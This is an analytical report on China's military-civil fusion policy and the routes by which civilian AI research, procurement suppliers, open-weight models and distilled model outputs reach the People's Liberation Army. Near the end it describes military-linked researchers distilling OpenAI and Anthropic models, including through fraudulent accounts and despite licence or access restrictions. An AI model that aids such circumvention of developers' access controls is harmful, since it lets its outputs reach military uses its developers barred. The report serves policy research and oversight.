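# How civil-military fusion policies route civilian AI research into military systems, and how that flow can be governed

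## What military-civil fusion is and how research reaches a military

Military-civil fusion (MCF), also called civil-military fusion, is China's strategy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology, people and money. The defence side includes the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which is China's armed forces, and the state-owned companies that arm it. The civilian side includes private firms, universities and research institutes. The United States and other countries also move civilian AI into their armed forces, but China has made the practice a national strategy run by a Communist Party commission.

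The strategy depends on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. One example from AI is the object detector, a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a labelled box around each thing it recognises. A carmaker trains one on street scenes labelled with pedestrians, cyclists and lorries. A military laboratory can take the same network, continue training it on aerial photographs labelled with launchers and warships, and feed the output to a targeting system. The network design, the training code and much of what the model has learned about edges and shapes carry over, but the military side has to supply the military images, the sensors and the link to a weapon. Singh (2026), in *China's Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India*, lists target recognition among the applications supported by computer vision and pattern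 recognition work at the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### From Deng's integration to a strategy without its name

Chinese policy at first mostly encouraged arms factories to serve the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged state-owned defence companies to make civilian and dual-use goods. Hu Jintao introduced the newer term, "military-civil fusion", in 2007, according to the Georgetown University study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Neither policy did much at first to bring private companies into defence work. Through the 1990s and 2000s the PLA still bought mainly from the state conglomerates it knew, sometimes because of graft, according to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai,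 2021), a policy brief from the Washington think tank CNAS.

Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015. Two years later the Party set up a central commission for it, headed by Xi, and every province then created its own. The government's 2017 plan for AI called for coordinated development of civilian and military applications, including command decisions, wargaming and equipment.

*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article from The Diplomat reposted by QOSHE, traces how the term then began to disappear from official use. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and that year's government work report was the last to contain it. Neither the five-year plan of March 2021 nor the current 15th plan, issued on 13 March 2026, includes it. According to the article, Beijing kept the policy but concealed it by dropping the label, which American officials had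 turned into a liability.

There is good evidence that the policy survived. The Party charter still listed fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision, and Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. In Qingdao, a civilian marine laboratory and the PLA Navy Submarine Academy founded a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF" in 2016, which later took a blander name but continued its undersea warfare research. The evidence for why the term became rarer is thinner and consists largely of timing. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear, but judge that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. Part of the change is that new terms have come into use. MP-IDSA's *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals* treats the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", another of Xi's phrases, as the successor to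 fusion. Searching recent Chinese documents for the old phrase alone will therefore miss some references to the policy.

The title of Chapter 56 of the current plan uses the phrase that replaced "military-civil fusion", but the chapter describes essentially the same policy. In the English text of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government commits to sharing resources between the military and civilian sides, making their technical standards interoperable, and improving the "channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from civilian sources. Chinese officials call this movement "spin-on" and the reverse "spin-off". Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, notes that no earlier plan under Xi included such "green channels" for spin-on. Tang takes them as a sign of trouble as well as intent, since exceptional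 measures suggest that the ordinary route is still obstructed. The PLA's newspaper had warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or stalling in some regions, and officials were still adjusting the certification procedures in 2025.

### Intelligentization

The demand for civilian AI comes from a second policy, the modernisation of the PLA. Chinese leaders describe it in three stages, which *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) lists as mechanization (modern machinery and equipment), informatization (networks, information systems and data) and intelligentization (AI and other emerging technologies). Informatization connects a radar, a satellite and a missile battery so they can exchange data. Intelligentization adds software that sorts the data, picks out likely targets and proposes what to do, so commanders can decide faster. One PLA request in the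 Georgetown collection was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

The stages overlap, and the current plan commits the PLA to pursuing all three at once. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes intelligentization as a top priority of Xi's, and one the PLA considers essential to matching or exceeding American military capability by mid-century. The state defence conglomerates have struggled to build the necessary technology, as Probasco and colleagues point out, so the PLA has turned to the commercial sector. Internet companies and universities have the data, computing power and staff that made modern AI possible, which shipyards and missile plants mostly lack.

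### Five routes from civilian research to military use

Civilian AI reaches the PLA through procurement contracts, shared laboratories and funding, people who change employers, published papers and model weights, and access to commercial models. These routes differ mainly in how much the civilian side has to cooperate.

Procurement is the most visible route. A PLA unit posts a request for proposals, companies and institutes bid, and the winner delivers a product or a prototype. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none that they identified was for a major weapons system, so this looks more like experimentation than like arming a force. The requests also described sensitive capabilities openly, probably because the PLA wanted to attract commercial firms that had never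 worked for it. It has had some success. McFaul and colleagues found that close to three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two AI contracts were companies that report no state ownership. Some requests name a civilian product. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, Georgetown researchers report requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms. Such a request does not show that the manufacturer took part, since a reseller could fill the order.

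Shared laboratories bring military and civilian researchers together before there is a product to buy. Kania and Laskai's CNAS brief gives the example of a joint laboratory between the search company Baidu and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence conglomerate. The laboratory's work reportedly included AI for command and control. Kania and Laskai also describe a machine-reading contest for military intelligence that a department of the Central Military Commission directed and Baidu and iFlytek helped to organise. Several hundred Chinese universities take military funding, teach military students, do defence research or host dedicated laboratories. Companies are funded partly through investment funds. Since 2015, Chinese governments and investors have set up more than 35 of these for fusion-related firms, with an anticipated total of over $68.5 billion. However,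 officials often announce what they hope to raise rather than what they hold, and some of the money may return to the state-owned arms industry.

People who join a defence company bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to get a training run to work. The best-documented flow of people is from the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven Chinese universities with long-standing, close ties to the defence industry. Six of them produced about 16 per cent of the employed graduates in a Georgetown dataset that Singh cites, but about 72 per cent of the graduates who joined major defence companies. The absolute number was modest, at some 6,000 recruits into state-owned defence enterprises. Because this flow is small and its main sources are known, it is easier to monitor than the other routes. The figures cover only first jobs, so they leave out engineers who move into defence after several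 years at a commercial AI company. They also leave out researchers who train abroad and return.

Published work can reach a military that has no relationship with whoever produced it. Military readers can use a paper that explains a method just as anyone else can. The same is true of open weights, which are model parameters (the numbers that training produces) that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. A military unit can download such a model, train it further on its own documents and run it on a closed network, where the developer can't monitor its use or switch it off. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models this way. In a report reprinted by NDTV as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters found that a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 mentioned DeepSeek models and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. These tenders are evidence of what units want to buy, but they don't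 show whether the resulting systems work or entered service.

The last route is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can work even when a developer keeps its weights private, because outsiders can still query the model. Reuters described a clear military case in July 2026, in a report reprinted by Aaj TV as *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used those summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was already old and weak by then, so the case is better evidence that the method is available than that the PLA gained much from it.

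Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell access in China. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, nevertheless used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a classifier that monitors social media, according to the same Reuters story on MyJoyOnline. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, according to a policy memo from Fudan University (2026). Those laboratories are commercial rather than military, but if a company trains its own model on a foreign model's outputs and then publishes the weights, a PLA unit can use the result without contacting the foreign developer.

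### Does fusion compel firms or pay them?

American officials have been the most blunt in claiming that China compels companies to share technology with its military. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that, by law, companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim in January 2020, adding that companies had to do so "under penalty of law". Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, granted that most governments want their militaries to have the best available technology, but wrote in a March 2020 New Paradigms Forum article, *The PRC's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy Is a Global Security Threat*, that the Party's "heavy-handed coerciveness" set China apart.

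*Military-Civil Fusion and the People's Republic of China*, a U.S. State Department fact sheet from May 2020, is the fullest short version of the U.S. government's account. It describes an effort to remove the barriers between civilian research and the arms industry and to acquire foreign technology by licit and illicit means. The means it lists are investment in private industry, talent recruitment programmes, the steering of academic collaboration towards military ends, forced technology transfer, intelligence gathering and theft. The department adds that universities and firms often contribute without their knowledge or consent. The list obscures how much of the transfer is compelled, because it groups investment, which is an inducement, with forced transfer, which is coercion, and theft, which needs no cooperation from the victim.

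Kania and Laskai object in particular to the claim that Chinese law makes participation in fusion compulsory. As of January 2021, they had found no statute that did so. The constitutional amendment that some American commentators cited was to the Party's constitution, which binds Party members, and it only names fusion in a list of strategies. China's legislature had been considering a fusion law for years without passing one, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal basis held the policy back.

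Chinese law does impose broad duties. The 1997 National Defense Law provided for legal responsibility where someone "refuses to perform national defense obligations". Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law gives citizens, enterprises and other organisations "duties and obligations to safeguard national security". The Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law also contain open-ended duties to assist. An official could stretch such wording to cover a demand for technology, but none of these laws sets up a procedure by which firms must hand over research to the PLA, and according to the CNAS brief they are unlikely to work as one. Descamps (2026), in *Open by Design, Exposed by Default*, describes fusion as creating legal pathways to civilian capabilities and information, but cautions against assuming that data transfer is automatic. Tang lists several regulations from early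 2026 that support the new five-year plan, but they cover matters such as military theory, fuel supply and Party discipline in the armed forces, not a duty on civilian firms to share technology.

Companies' behaviour is stronger evidence than the law of whether compulsion is routine, because Kania and Laskai concede that the Party does not need a law to get its way. If officials want a technology badly enough, they can force a company to surrender it, and the company has little hope of redress in court. Yet if compulsion were routine, participation should be high. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 per cent of private high-tech enterprises did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Many that might have wanted such work could not get it, because the necessary licences could cost as much as a million yuan (about $141,000) and take years, and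 companies with foreign investors did not qualify. Firms also stall when the state makes demands, as the ride-hailing company Didi did when it answered a regulator's request for user data with paper printouts.

The inducements, by contrast, are easy to identify. A company that completes a public military contract may get access to later, unadvertised PLA contracts, often with better margins than civilian sales. McFaul and colleagues explain that registered suppliers also receive subsidies and a better reputation. The large number of companies bidding for small contracts is more consistent with these inducements than with orders from above, although the Georgetown team is careful not to attribute the turnout to fusion policy. The 2 per cent estimate is also seven years old, and participation may no longer be so low.

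The Pentagon's more recent language is closer to this account than Pence's was. In a December 2025 report to Congress, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), officials wrote that the PLA uses fusion "mechanisms" to secure continuous support from academic and commercial AI researchers, and that these give it "an opportunity" to build private-sector breakthroughs into military systems. The quoted passage does not mention a legal duty. Fusion can be important even if researchers are not compelled to take part. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that the strategy was a consequential part of Beijing's attempt to catch up with and surpass the United States.

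On this evidence, the state usually relies on incentives to obtain civilian research and holds coercion in reserve. For anyone considering a Chinese partner, its past contracts, funders, joint laboratories and licences are therefore more informative than its nationality. The absence of a legal duty to share is weak reassurance, since a company that wants military business will share its work willingly. The dispute over incentives and coercion doesn't matter for published papers and open-weight models, because the PLA can use them without asking, paying or compelling anyone.

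## Finding out who supplies AI to China's military

The PLA posts requests for bids and award notices for many of its purchases on a public procurement platform. The award notices, which name the winners, are the best open record of which companies and universities take military money for AI work. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used these notices and identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. Researchers extracted the buyer, supplier and price from the notices by hand, according to CSET's data release.

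The fullest recent account is the 2025 study by McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, which covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The jump from 343 to 2,857 doesn't measure growth, because the older set covers only April to November 2020 and the researchers selected it differently.

### How a notice becomes a data point

Most of the 2,857 documents are winning-bid announcements, and the rest announce purchases from a single chosen supplier. Each describes the product or service and identifies the winner, and 2,090 of them (73 per cent) include prices. The winning-bid announcements also list up to three of the bidders. The buyer is usually a PLA unit but occasionally a state-owned defence company, so a few of the contracts counted as military are between two suppliers.

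To find the AI-related notices, the team searched for a long list of Chinese keywords, such as the terms for "machine translation", "swarm" and "target recognition". They classified each result by its title, using one list of words that suggest AI and another of words that suggest something else. Separately, they had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, classify each notice against a written definition. The team accepted the answer if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the document and decided.

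The definition is broad. It excludes medical systems but includes data collection and labelling, as well as hardware that "may incorporate or enable AI-enabled systems", so a drone purchase can count as an AI contract. Chengdu JOUAV Automation, a listed drone maker, is among the top companies in the data with 12 contracts, most of them for drones and related equipment.

The word lists are also crude. "Software", "server" and "data" all count as signs of AI. The list of non-AI words includes "equipment", "communication" and the single character for electricity, which is also the first character of the Chinese words for "electronic" and "electromagnetic". An electronic-warfare project could easily match that second list, and the team would depend on the language model and a human reviewer to keep it in the count. Having two methods and a tie-breaker makes this tolerable, but the total of 2,857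 depends heavily on where the team set the boundary between AI and non-AI.

Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a report from a commercial data company, draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020. Using just two keywords, "smart" and "intelligence", the company flagged 1,617 tenders, far fewer than Georgetown found in two years. The total number of procurement records is also uncertain. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts the procurement platform's output at around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, Datenna's entire collection would amount to about five weeks of postings, so the two figures evidently count different things. Neither is a sound basis for estimating AI's share of PLA procurement.

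After selecting the notices, McFaul and colleagues grouped winning subsidiaries under their parent companies. For example, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned missile producer, has one drone-making subsidiary that won four contracts and another that won six, and the team credited all ten to the parent. Grouping reduced the number of organisations with at least two contracts from 439 to 338. Without it, the conglomerates would look smaller and the supplier base more diverse than they are. However, the method works only if a subsidiary discloses its parent.

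The team then put each of the 338 into one of three categories. State-owned enterprises are companies that report state ownership. Research institutions are universities or laboratories that no state-owned enterprise oversees. Nontraditional vendors are companies that do not report state ownership. Because this last category depends on what companies report about themselves, a nontraditional vendor is not necessarily private or new to defence work.

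### Contracts and money give different answers

In all, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues classified only the 338 that won two or more, so their best-known finding, that nearly three-quarters of suppliers are nontraditional vendors, does not cover the other 1,222 winners. Those one-time winners make up 78 per cent of winners and, by subtraction, took about $148 million of the $535.5 million in stated contract value.

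The figures for the 338 repeat winners are as follows.

| Supplier type | Organisations | Contracts | Share of contracts | Stated value | Share of value | Average priced contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 411 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

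The number of contracts won by state-owned suppliers is an estimate. Dividing their $242.9 million total by the average of $747,340 gives 325 contracts with prices. Since 21 per cent of their contracts had no price, the full number should be about 411. As a check, adding the contracts in the three categories to the 1,222 won by one-time winners gives 2,820, close to the actual total of 2,857.

Nontraditional vendors won nearly half the contracts but about a quarter of the money, and these shares were roughly reversed for state-owned companies. The gap arises because state-owned companies win larger contracts and more of them per organisation. A typical nontraditional vendor won three contracts worth about $415,000 in total, while the average state-owned group won ten, worth about $6 million.

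The share by count shows how widely military buyers spread their orders, so it is more useful for judging how likely a Chinese technology company is to have done a small job for the PLA. The share by value is a better starting point for identifying the suppliers the PLA relies on most. Neither share measures military importance, since a target-recognition algorithm costing $170,000 could matter more than a $5 million data system.

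Missing prices hardly affect the comparison. Research institutions left them out most often, in 36 per cent of cases, against 21 or 22 per cent for the other two groups. If the unpriced contracts were worth the average for their category, the state-owned share would fall only from 63 to 61 per cent. (The unpriced ones could of course be the unusual ones.)

How suppliers are classified makes a much bigger difference. State-owned conglomerates run their own research institutes, which won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half the value of all contracts in the state-owned category. McFaul and colleagues count these institutes as state-owned because their parent companies are. Counting them as research institutions instead would give research institutions the largest share of contract value, at 46 per cent, and reduce the state-owned share to 28 per cent. The nontraditional vendors'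 share would stay at 26 per cent. The finding that nontraditional vendors receive about a quarter of the money is therefore more robust than the ranking of the other two groups.

The study also found that nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid on, while state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. McFaul and colleagues suggest that this challenges the belief that state-owned companies face little competition. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison includes only organisations that had won at least twice, which leaves out roughly 2,000 bidders that never won anything. The notices also list no more than three bidders each. A fair test would need every bid, including those from companies that gave up.

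The team counted 1,039 procurement notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent. The report incorrectly gives the increase as 16 per cent, which may come from dividing the rise of 210 by the 2024 total instead of the 2023 total. That calculation gives 16.8 per cent. Stated value rose more slowly, by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The comparison starts in May because a set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing, so comparing the full calendar years would overstate the growth. Even the corrected figure is based on only two data points.

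### The suppliers

Most of the organisations at the top of the list have long-standing ties to the PLA. Eleven of the 15 with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with institutes across the country, won 92 contracts worth $19.8 million, and 44 of its affiliates appeared as bidders. One of them, the Institute of Automation in Beijing, won work on processing audio data and on using AI to detect magnetic anomalies, probably for sensing. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts from 155 bids.

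All of the Seven Sons of National Defence won contracts, 114 in total. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an led the group with 33. It received almost $700,000 in November 2023 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", and about $167,000 two months later for a decision-control system combining human and machine input. The first notice, typical of the vaguer ones, gives the supplier and price but not the algorithm's purpose.

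Universities without a formal defence role are harder to spot. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of China's leading centres of AI research, won 15 contracts in the two years, including one for research on controlling neural-network decision modules. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that in January 2024 researchers at the university published a study of automated "kill webs" for combat at sea, in which AI would reassign weapons as the battle changed. Six days later the military announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea. Six days is too short for the paper to have prompted the tender, so the paper and the bid probably came from the same line of work. If so, the paper was an early public sign of a military project.

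Tsinghua University won seven contracts, including one for software that generates false targets to test the AI on drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms interpret their surroundings as they navigate. McFaul and colleagues note that the contracts they found at civilian universities were not for basic research and had clear military uses. Most of the 55 research institutions in the repeat-winner group are civilian universities, so a list of the Seven Sons covers only a small part of the academic supply.

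iFlytek Digital was the only company among the nontraditional vendors to win as many as 20 contracts, including ones for a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-support system. The Georgetown rules classify it as nontraditional because it does not report being owned by or affiliated with a state company or research institute, but that classification can miss less direct ties. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, owned iFlytek Digital until 2021. It then reportedly sold its shares, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives.

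Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six contracts, falls into the same category. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying a complete military system. McFaul and colleagues accept that many nontraditional vendors "almost certainly" have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state. Their data show that the PLA buys from many companies outside the traditional conglomerates, but don't show how independent of the state those companies are.

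Most of these vendors are small and young, with two-thirds started after 2010. Nontraditional vendors made up 208 of the 214 companies with less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. They tend to offer a few specialised products, while the conglomerates sell whole families of equipment. Their locations reflect both the defence and technology industries. Beijing has 73 of them, and Guangdong, a province with little tradition of arms production but much commercial technology, has 16.

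### The private integrators

An integrator takes an existing model, connects it to a customer's data and computers, and delivers a working system. In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, an article for The Diplomat, Sun (2026) argues that small private companies have become the PLA's main integrators. Sun attributes this to two conditions. First, American chip controls have made these companies dependent on Huawei hardware and on the goodwill of the state, which military work helps to secure. Second, because anyone can download a capable open-weight model, the advantage goes to whoever can customise and install it fastest.

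The main example is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company with 266 employees in a coal-mining province. It holds clearance for classified projects and has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents. Sun attributes the falsification to the same agility that helps private companies win contracts, since demand for AI is growing faster than the supply of proven systems. That explanation is plausible, but one penalty isn't enough evidence for it, and Sun also writes that such violations are common in PLA procurement.

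Cheung and Lau provide some independent support for the wider argument. They found that private companies had won a majority of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, and suggested that state-owned enterprises adapt more slowly. But their sample was small. They describe dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, whereas Sun refers to hundreds of DeepSeek-specific tenders. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. Cheung and Lau also describe 100 Trust's large defence contracts as being for AI hardware, which makes the company an awkward example of a nimble software integrator.

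The Georgetown figures don't support Sun's claim that private companies, and not the state defence industry, are "doing most of the delivering". Nontraditional vendors won about half of the repeat winners' contracts but only 26 per cent of the value, and an award does not prove delivery. Sun also treats the 338 repeat winners as though they were all the organisations that had won AI contracts. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that companies outside the state conglomerates win many of the smaller AI jobs, and perhaps most of those that involve adapting a commercial language model.

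### What the PLA asks for

Award notices identify suppliers but often contain little detail about the product. Requests for proposals contain more because bidders need to know what to build. Probasco and colleagues used the same filter to select the requests for their *Wish List*. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and left most drones, robots and chips for later studies. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a later article by the same researchers, which adds unmanned combat vehicles to the list.

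Many requests were for decision-support systems, which collect information and recommend actions to a commander. Some would gather news, social media posts and business data to forecast unrest or political tension abroad. Others would allocate resources or pass target data from sensors to weapons. Probasco and colleagues think such systems especially appeal to the PLA because its leaders distrust the judgement of their own officers.

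Most of the targeting requests concerned the early steps of finding, identifying and tracking an object. The PLA wanted software to combine satellite radar, video and infrared images, detect camouflaged objects and recognise submarines from sonar recordings. One group of requests was for improving how torpedoes home in on their targets, and others were for algorithms to determine the orbits of satellites. The emphasis on ships, submarines and space suggests that the PLA is trying to offset American strengths.

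The PLA also asked for tools for persuasion and surveillance. One unit wanted a deepfake system that could replace faces in videos, with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted a way to detect deepfakes. A base-security request listed more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Other documents called for software to recover deleted data from phones or to scan thousands of people's social media accounts for signs of gambling, though it is unclear whether these people were soldiers or civilians.

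Many items on the list are less exotic, such as weather and tide forecasts, translation from Ukrainian and English, seabed mapping and routine network maintenance. These items may matter most for tracing civilian research because they overlap with ordinary academic work. For example, tracking fish migrations requires some of the same methods as detecting undersea vehicles. An oceanographer or a speech-recognition researcher could contribute to something the PLA wants without working on a weapon.

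Translation adds some uncertainty. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object to detect, so a request for "target detection" in space might concern surveillance rather than attack. Some of the space requests mention an "algorithm" that may be ordinary orbital mechanics, not AI. Probasco and colleagues included these doubtful cases and, for similar reasons, did not count requests by task. Their study supports claims about what the PLA wants, but not a ranking of its priorities by number of requests.

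The requests include both early notices of an intention to buy and open tenders, so one purchase may be counted more than once, and some awards never become public. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests therefore does not give a success rate.

Many of the requests also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies. The PLA can still get a newer company's technology if an older company installs it, and some tenders name models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

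### What the notices leave out

Classified contracts are the largest gap in the data. McFaul and colleagues say their data almost certainly understate what the Chinese defence sector buys, and the $535.5 million they could add up over two years is a tiny fraction of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The missing contracts probably also differ from the public ones. State-owned companies have historically held nearly all the major weapons work, often without competition, while the public requests seem to cater partly to commercial newcomers. Public notices therefore likely overstate nontraditional vendors' share of military AI as a whole, although these vendors' unadvertised follow-on contracts are also missing, which would have the opposite effect.

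An organisation's absence from the data is therefore poor evidence that it does no military work. A listing is much better evidence that it does, because the PLA itself has named the winner. A careful reader should still check for a mistaken match caused by a similar company name, a reseller or a distant subsidiary.

An award shows that a buyer chose a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that any unit still uses it. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests led to workable systems, and an April 2026 update by two of the Georgetown researchers, published by Emerging Technology Observatory, is equally cautious about the extent of adoption. The 100 Trust case supports this caution, since a company with large contracts and a security clearance had falsified its bidding documents. Sun recommends looking at repeat awards, defence-related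 hiring and verified records of delivery. Repeat awards are the easiest of these to find in the notices, and they suggest that buyers were willing to return, though they could also reflect good connections.

The data can't show that fusion policy produced this supplier base either. The timing fits, since 73 of the nontraditional vendors were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was raising fusion to a national strategy. But China's commercial technology sector was growing rapidly anyway, and a company founded in 2016 might have sought military customers without any encouragement. McFaul and colleagues call the cause unclear in their summary but go slightly further in their conclusion, writing that Beijing's efforts "may be yielding results". To test this, researchers would need comparable award data from before the reforms or from similar technologies that the reforms did not affect, and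 the notices, which begin in 2023, include neither.

Checking the work is also becoming harder. The requests behind the *Wish List* are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders have to ask them for the sources. China has also restricted foreign access to the company registries and court records that researchers need to identify owners and parent companies. But the Georgetown team was still finding relevant new notices in 2026. Anyone who plans to rely on a notice should save the original Chinese text and the supplier's registration details when they find it.

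## Tracing a published model or method into a military laboratory

Award notices name the PLA's suppliers but seldom identify the research behind a product. To find out whether a particular paper or model has reached a military laboratory, an investigator has to search for it in military journals, patents and tenders. The results can range from a passing mention to evidence of daily use. The ladder below ranks the evidence by how close it comes to military use.

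| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation: a military author cites a civilian paper or model | The author knew about the work | Whether anyone tried it |
| Experiment: military researchers use the method or model in a test | They could obtain it and make it run | Whether it works outside the test, and whether any unit wants it |
| Tender: a military buyer names the model in a request | A unit wanted that model for a stated purpose | Whether the purchase went ahead |
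| Award: the buyer chooses a supplier | The buyer committed to a purchase | Whether the supplier delivered, and with which model |
| Fielding: a unit uses the system in its regular work | The technology reached military use | How much it helps, and how much of that is due to the model |

More evidence of the same kind does not move a case up the ladder. A hundred citations prove only that military authors knew about a paper. A technology can also skip rungs, as when a unit asks for a well-known model that no military researcher has written about. Because of this, and because most experiments probably lead to no purchase, a tender is not evidence that an earlier experiment succeeded.

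A paper's citation of a model can be weak evidence that a military system uses it. *艾武大模型+* ("Aiwu Large Model+"), a paper on a Chinese military language-model system, says that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA could support mission planning and decision-making in command systems (Cui, 2024). The People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, helped to fund the work. Cui's introduction also mentions the Pentagon's generative AI group, Lima, so American military interest seems to have been part of the case for the project. The paper shows that the researchers were thinking about the American models, but not that Aiwu contains any of them.

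### ChatBIT and the early Llama experiments

In 2024 a model called ChatBIT drew attention to how easily a military laboratory could adapt open weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* how they built it from LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta introduced in early 2023. They trained LLaMA-13B further on about 100,000 dialogue records gathered online, to improve its answers to questions about military intelligence drawn from public material.

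ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot built on the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Familiar phrasing can raise these scores, as can accuracy, and ChatBIT had been trained on military material, so a small lead over a general chatbot is about what one would expect.

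ChatBIT therefore counts as an experiment. In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a Jamestown Foundation article, Cheung (2024) reported that the researchers considered it ready for military question answering and operational support, but this is not evidence that any unit adopted it. Cheung also described a simulation at the state aircraft maker AVIC in which adding Llama 2 to a radar-jamming system raised its score by roughly 25 to 31 per cent. Work at the state arms maker Norinco dealt with controlling simulated forces. A heading in the article describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for electronic warfare, but the evidence under it comes from simulation.

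Cheung attributed ChatBIT to researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, but only two of the paper's six authors were there. Three were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and another was at Minzu University of China. The Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder, supported the work. An investigator who searched only for papers with a military first author would have missed the paper.

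LLaMA-13B is long obsolete, and the PLA tenders described below name Chinese models instead. The case is still a useful precedent for anyone who relies on licence terms, because Meta's licence prohibited military use and the researchers openly named the model in a defence journal anyway.

### The review of July 2026

At the end of July 2026, Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation published a much larger collection of cases. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung analysed over 60 of the papers for Jamestown, which shared its research with Reuters. Reuters reporters then checked the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases. The main finding was that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on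 outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The figure of 80 is the size of the whole collection, which also includes work that distils Chinese models and work that only makes a model smaller, so it is not the number of times this happened. Cheung (2026) writes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Jamestown's own account, that most of the distillation research for public security seems to involve Chinese models. Cheung and Reuters were looking for distillation, so their collection can't show how common it is in Chinese military research overall.

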